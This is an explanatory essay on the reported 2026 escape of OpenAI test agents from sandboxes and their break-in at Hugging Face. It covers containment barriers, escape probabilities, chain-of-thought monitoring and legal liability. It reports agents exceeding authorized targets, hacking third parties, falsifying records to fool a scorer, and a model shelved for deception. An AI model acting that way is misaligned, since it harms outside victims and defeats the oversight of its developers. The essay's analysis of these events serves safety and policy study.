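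A few weeks later, Axios reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents wouldn't swarm and escape. Cotra called concentrating only on securing test environments a "losing battle." A company can strengthen its sandboxes, but in six months its agents will be much more capable, and if their motivations haven't changed, they will try their hardest to find holes.

The August explanation fits most of the incidents better. In Irregular's tests and at AISI, the agents could use an open internet connection, and a working block on outside traffic would have protected the victims. The attack on Hugging Face is different because the agents exploited flaws in the software store that were unknown to OpenAI. Axios's August article mentioned an unknown flaw, but OpenAI hadn't yet published its account of how the agents got back online within a day of its repairs.

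Even so, OpenAI could have avoided depending so heavily on a single barrier. Ram Varadarajan, the chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told Axios that when safety testing depends entirely on the test environment holding, the environment becomes the vulnerability. Robert Costello of Merlin Group expected AI companies to lead the way in designing systems that assume people will make errors. (Varadarajan and Nahum both run security companies, so they have a commercial interest in the view that better security would help, but it's a sensible view anyway.)

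Several barriers are better than one if they fail independently. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of getting past each of three barriers. Its chance of getting past all three is 1 in 8,000, so a company whose agents make 10,000 attempts should expect about one escape. If a more capable agent has a 20% chance at each barrier, four times as high, its chance of getting past all three is 64 times as high, or 1 in 125. The company should then expect about 80 escapes from the same number of attempts.

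The calculation also understates the risk from both agents. If one administrator's password opens all three barriers, an agent that steals it needs to succeed only once. And when agents can communicate, one agent's discovery helps all the others, so 10,000 attempts aren't independent.

This supports Cotra's worry about barriers made of software. The companies will also have better models to defend their systems, but Rescorla thinks AI currently favors attackers and may for some time. A computer with no network connection is less vulnerable to this trend, because an agent that gets better at exploiting network software still has no network to use.

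By Anderson's standard, companies probably never could guarantee containment, at least for agents that write and run their own programs, although the claim that they can "no longer" do so suggests that they once could. The missing guarantee began to matter when agents became good enough at hacking. So one can accept both Axios's August account of the past and Cotra's forecast. A company could correct every mistake that the August article describes and still find its sandboxes inadequate for the next model.

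Cotra would prefer to change what agents are trying to do. In September, Axios reported that she wanted companies, researchers and governments to develop a new science and minimum standards so that models are no longer inclined to cheat on tests. In other words, she thinks containment can't succeed for long without better compliance. Under AISI's policy, containment has to work because nobody can yet rely on compliance. AISI's approach is safer for a test next week, since a company can disconnect a computer today but can't produce a new science by then.

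### What strict limits cost

Although disconnecting computers works well, companies don't always do it, because an agent's usefulness comes largely from its access. For example, a language model with no tools can't look up today's weather. Rescorla notes that a developer can make an agent more capable just by adding tools, because the tools come with descriptions and the model can usually work out how to use them. But some tools can run any command on the user's computer, which makes it "very difficult to reason about the safety of any given tool."

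OpenAI and AISI left routes to the internet open so their agents could get software, and Irregular defended internet access as realistic. If Irregular is right, an offline test may underestimate what a model could do for a real attacker, and a company might then release the model with too few protections.

One compromise is for a tester to copy the software that agents are likely to need and give each sandbox its own copy, with no connection to the others. The agents could install what they wanted from their copy but couldn't use it to leave messages or reach the internet. The tester would have to choose the software in advance, though, and the agents would do worse whenever the tester left out something they needed.

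Requiring human approval also has drawbacks. An agent that asks before every purchase is safer but less useful, and a user who has approved 50 harmless requests may stop reading them. Desai and Riedl suggest that an agent should instead explain its plan before taking any step it can't reverse. The user could then add a price limit or correct a misunderstanding. This would work well for Marla's book but would be far less practical for a test in which thousands of agents run for days. It also relies on the agent to describe its plan accurately.

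The Air Force faced a similar choice in 1972. It could already keep secrets safe by using separate computers for separate jobs, or by clearing everyone who used a machine to see the most secret information on it, but both methods were expensive. Anderson estimated that a secure shared system might cut the cost of running computers that handled classified data by 20 to 40 percent. The Air Force wanted better barriers because isolation cost too much, and AI companies are under the same kind of pressure.

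### Containment without control

Even perfect isolation would leave part of the problem unsolved, because people still need to use what the agent produces. If an agent in a sandbox writes software with a hidden flaw, the flaw gets out with the software, through a channel the developer deliberately allowed. Lampson's tax program could similarly leak secrets by encoding them in its bill, which the program's author was entitled to see. Somebody therefore has to check the agent's work, and that becomes harder as agents produce more of it.

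Ritika Verma makes a related distinction in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (December 2026), written for the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. She argues that companies moved quickly to tighten containment after the summer, but that people's ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what AI can do. Developers need to be able to see what an AI is doing before they can contain or control it.

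OpenAI removed the shared software store, and AISI committed to offline hacking tests. These are substantial changes that move closer to Lampson's total isolation, which is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to find every flaw in a trusted program.

Changes to training, such as OpenAI's plan to have models report broken problems, may mean fewer agents try to escape, which would help even if the barriers were no stronger.

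To improve detection, OpenAI upgraded the software that reads its agents' chains of thought. This kind of improvement is probably the most urgent, but the software may work less well on agents that disguise their reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently didn't disguise theirs.

It will be hard to tell whether the changes have worked. In 1972 the military was already paying "tiger teams" to break into its computers, and Anderson thought a failed attempt would show only that one team hadn't found a way in, not that the system was secure. None of the teams Anderson knew of had failed. Anderson also doubted that adding protections afterwards could make an insecure system secure, and OpenAI's first repair to the software store lasted less than a day. A few months without a known escape could mean that the new barriers are holding, or that an agent has got out and nobody has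 noticed. Anthropic didn't discover January's Claude break-in until after July.

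## Who answers for what an agent does

To a lawyer like Desai, the word "rogue" suggests a defense. An employer can sometimes avoid paying for harm an employee caused by showing that the employee acted alone and for private reasons. Morrisons, a British supermarket chain, won on this ground in 2020. An employee had posted the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online, and the UK Supreme Court treated the leak as a personal vendetta rather than part of his job.

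The employee went to prison, but software can't be imprisoned and has no money for damages, so a company that successfully blames its software leaves the victim with nobody to sue. Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for telling a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount later, which wasn't the airline's policy. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions," according to *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI liability. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

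Desai and Riedl cite the case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They warn that treating software as a person could give it legal personhood and "liability shields," which would make it harder to hold anyone accountable. They consider an AI agent a tool and hold people responsible for what their tools do.

### One break-in under four kinds of law

Suppose a developer runs a hacking test, and its agent escapes the sandbox and breaks into a company that hosts software. Nobody at the developer told it to do this, and nobody noticed for a week. The host spends $2 million on investigators and new passwords and wants the developer to pay. California law matters most here because OpenAI has its headquarters there.

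Agency law governs people who act for others. The relationship begins when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent has authority to do what the principal asked for and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Riedl and Desai give the example of an assistant who has to get a document delivered overnight for at most $100. The assistant may choose a $95 courier over the $75 postal service, but an assistant who spends $150 owes the boss the extra $50. The courier, a third party, needs to know whom the assistant represents to know who will pay.

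In the break-in, the developer authorized attacks on the test's target, but no sensible assistant would think this covered a stranger's servers. A human agent who attacked those servers would have exceeded their authority and would be personally liable. Personal liability doesn't work for software, which can't pay, doesn't fear dismissal and never agreed to be anybody's agent. Desai and Riedl therefore think agency law can guide the people who build agents, but only by analogy.

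Even the analogy wouldn't help the developer much. Courts often hold employers responsible for wrongs that employees commit while trying to do their jobs, sometimes even when the employer had forbidden the method. The Morrisons employee wanted revenge, whereas the agent broke in to pass its developer's test. Desai describes an agent as software pursuing an objective somebody gave it, which would make it harder for the developer to argue that the agent was acting for its own purposes.

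Negligence fits much better, because it concerns the developer's own conduct. The host would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, fell short of that duty, and so caused a loss for which courts award damages. Judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose with nobody aboard. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

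B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Courts don't usually do the sum, but it shows why foreseeability matters. Suppose that monitoring the test would cost $50,000 and would prevent the $2 million break-in. If the developer has reason to think the chance of a break-in is 1%, the expected loss is $20,000, and it can reasonably do without the monitoring. Then an alert shows that agents have already got online. The chance is now perhaps 10% and the expected loss is $200,000, so a developer that carries on without monitoring is careless. The software and the sandbox are the same as before, but the developer knows more about them.

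OpenAI had both general and specific warnings. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, from The Decoder, recounts that METR had published a report on 44 incidents in May 2026, including sandbox escapes and attempts to cover tracks. OpenAI had contributed models and private information to that report. Desai's point that computer scientists have recognized the problem for decades would also help the host, but the June 27 alert would be more useful to its lawyers than Norbert Wiener's writing from 1960.

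The host could also compare the developer with its peers. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, told the *PBS NewsHour* in a segment by Brangham and Norris that OpenAI's monitoring was "not really industry standard" for cybersecurity. The developer might reply that other AI companies were no better. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many of them rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. But a whole industry can be careless. In 1932 Hand ruled against the owners of tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

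The developer might next argue that the agent, not the company, caused the loss. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from asserting as a defense that it "autonomously caused the harm." They may still offer evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. For example, the developer could blame a contractor that had connected the test to the internet, or the host for leaving a password in a public file.

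The law changes less than its supporters' speeches might suggest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with the autonomy defense, and plaintiffs still have to prove everything they had to prove before. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared courts would read it as barring any evidence about how an AI behaved, a concern that the final text mostly resolves.

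The host's claim could also fail because California courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak emptied a Los Angeles neighborhood, because the leak hadn't damaged their property. A court might reject the host's claim for its $2 million bill for the same reason, unless its lawyers could show that altering servers and stealing credentials counts as property damage.

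Under product liability, the host would not have to prove carelessness, but it would have to show a design defect or a failure to warn of a danger. Plaintiffs are already trying this against OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes both claims alongside negligence, and McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) discusses a similar suit over the suicide of a 23-year-old ChatGPT user. But strict liability developed around companies that put products on the market, and the developer never sold its test agent to anyone. The theory would fit better if the agent that broke in had belonged to a customer who bought the model.

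Computer-crime law covers hacking, but it usually requires intent or knowledge. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. California's Penal Code applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes somebody else to access it. The developer's staff didn't know about the break-in. The host could argue that they were willfully blind, which generally means they believed a break-in was very likely and deliberately avoided finding out, but ignoring an alarm is usually only careless.

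Courts generally treat a principal as knowing what its human agent knows. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. If a court treated that software as a legal agent, it might attribute this "knowledge" to OpenAI. Desai and Riedl fear that treating software as a person would shield companies, but in this case it could help to convict OpenAI.

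### Three views on new rules

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that much of the law makes liability depend on what somebody intended. Since software has no intentions, a company could escape liability by having software do what its employees may not. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards instead. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or compare its behavior with what a careful person would have done, and then hold the people who built or used it responsible. Under either standard, the host in the hypothetical case wouldn't have to find an engineer who knew about the break-in.

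Desai and Riedl complain that this language leads readers to credit software with human capabilities. But they acknowledge that Ayres and Balkin know software lacks intentions and are mainly concerned with which people should be responsible. The two pairs disagree less than one would think from the footnotes. A presumed intention is a legal fiction, and it is dangerous only if courts treat it as fact.

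The disagreement with Noam Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, is more practical. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user can't foresee every method the agent might try. With a human agent, the user could offer a bonus, check the accounts and sue over any theft. Kolt thinks such incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all fail for software that works at great speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents visible to outsiders and to settle who is liable for them.

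Desai and Riedl argue that Kolt overlooks tools programmers already have, uses terms like "visibility" that are too vague for an engineer to build from, and pays too little attention to third parties. They conclude that existing technical and legal arrangements are adequate if developers keep improving how they train their models. They would guide that training with duties from agency law, such as loyalty to the user, applied as "soft law," or expectations that the government doesn't directly enforce.

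The summer's events support Desai and Riedl's point about third parties but, on the whole, not their conclusion. Hugging Face wasn't buying from OpenAI's agents or selling to them, so online shopping protections, such as disputing a charge, didn't help it. For a week it didn't know whose agents they were. It later counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder, or roughly five a minute. No person could have supervised the agents by reading along at that pace, which was Kolt's worry. Still, OpenAI's worst mistakes broke long-standing rules of computer security, and courts can punish those mistakes under existing law.

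### What happened in court

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that had not itself been hacked, filed the first suit over the attack, suing OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29, 2026. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST acted because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, wasn't doing so, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

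LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer-crime law, but it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge unlawful business practices if they have suffered a loss themselves. LASST's loss is dozens of hours of staff time spent briefing people about the attack. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted that a doctors' association could sue on a similar basis. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's staff caused this with actual knowledge or willful blindness. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

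LASST wants an order, not damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from, among other things, *knowingly* accessing other people's computers, directly or through agents. Whitmer hopes this would push the industry to change how it develops models. But the problem in July was that OpenAI didn't know about the access, and a company could obey that part of the order while its agents broke into other people's computers without its knowledge.

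The state's own case is broader. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October. On November 16 Bonta sued. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of deceptive claims about safety. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something everybody shares, such as a clean river, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end the interference. The theory suits this case because Bonta can cite the danger to every computer on the internet without having to calculate any one victim's losses.

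Bonta's lawyers reject the "rogue" story much as Desai does. In the California Attorney General's *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, they dismiss "science fiction fantasies" and call the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, they say, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. They also allege that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. These are allegations, and both cases are at an early stage. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI," as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

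Florida's attorney general asked a court on September 28 to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The Federal Trade Commission has confirmed that it is investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers. President Trump, by contrast, laid out a safety framework under which the companies would regulate themselves.

### What developers have to report

Lawsuits depend on somebody finding out what happened. Three laws require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents to the authorities.

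| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Broadly the same incidents | 72 hours |
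| The EU's AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" |

It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face meets any of these tests. Nobody was hurt. The agents falsified records, but mostly to fool an automated scorer, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer. The closest match is in the EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed and which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the victim, although being told is what Services Australia would have found most useful after the Medicare break-in.

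A report to a regulator doesn't have to explain why an agent misbehaved. Soon after OpenAI admitted to the attack, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behavior. Ideally, METR would also have them retrain a model without some of that data to see how its behavior changes.

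The investigation METR then helped to conduct fell well short of this because OpenAI set the terms, which excluded how the behavior originated in training and how well the company's safeguards worked. A court deciding a negligence claim would most want to know about those two things. Airlines, by contrast, don't choose which questions investigators may ask after a plane crash. A subpoena can obtain more information than an investigation the company agrees to, though if Bonta's account is right, it hasn't yet obtained much.

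### Holding a model back

OpenAI showed in September that it could stop a release when it wanted to. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described how the company dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people authorized.

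OpenAI could decline to sell the model without knowing how to fix it, which is the simplest form of control over deployment. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to sell. Shelving a product protects its customers but does little for outsiders if the company keeps running the model, or others like it, in tests.

Waiting is also expensive. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale in November. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to delay for safety work. The invented numbers show what one company gains, depending on its rival's choice.

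| | Rival waits | Rival goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | 1 |
| Go ahead | 5 | 2 |
| Go ahead, with expected damages of 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Without damages, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies go ahead and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited. With damages of 2.5, waiting gives a company a higher payoff whatever its rival does. Liability can therefore protect a company's control over deployment from competitive pressure, as well as compensate victims.

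That works only if the damages are large and every serious competitor faces them. Hugging Face hasn't sued so far and LASST isn't asking for money, so the expected damages from an attack like July's look small. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out is self-interested but reasonable here, because a penalty on only one company leaves its rivals with the same reasons to hurry. California's courts will also find it hard to reach a developer in China.

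### Whether blame hides the danger

Häggström's objection to the "didn't go rogue" framing applies to Desai's essay too. Desai doesn't say that there is little to worry about, but a reader may well conclude this after learning that the agents were only software and that computer scientists have long understood how to control it. A foreseeable danger can still be enormous, and a lawyer who calls an accident preventable is usually accusing somebody rather than reassuring the public. But "long understood" does suggest that the remedy is ready to use, which is true of monitoring and separate sandboxes but not of training an agent to respect every limit.

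Relying on responsibility also works less well when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $20 billion. A company worth $500 billion can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, and it would refuse to spend $10 billion on a precaution that everybody else would want. Courts can make companies careful about break-ins like July's, but governments need rules that apply before the test begins for disasters that would bankrupt the company responsible or leave nobody in a position to sue. One way to do this is Marcus's proposal, which would require companies to follow best practices that change over time and make them criminally liable if they cause harm by ignoring them.

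Higgins makes the opposite charge, that talk of agents escaping their makers' control gives the companies an excuse. It can, if people take it to mean that nobody could have stopped the agent. But a company that knows it lacks control over its agents is still responsible for the harm they cause. Bonta's lawyers reject the word "rogue" and hold OpenAI's "inability to control its AI models" against it.

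The law is harsher still on some activities that remain dangerous however careful people are. Somebody who keeps a tiger or blasts rock with dynamite generally has to pay for any injuries, even if they made no mistake. Courts have mostly reserved this rule for physical harm, so it might not cover stolen passwords. But the pessimists' argument implies that running AI agents is the same kind of activity. If Hobbhahn is right that developers can't yet control their models' behavior, a company that runs them anyway has a weaker claim to leniency than one that forgot to turn on the monitoring. Loss of control excuses a developer only if it was both unforeseeable and unpreventable, and after July 2026 no developer could plausibly call it unforeseeable.
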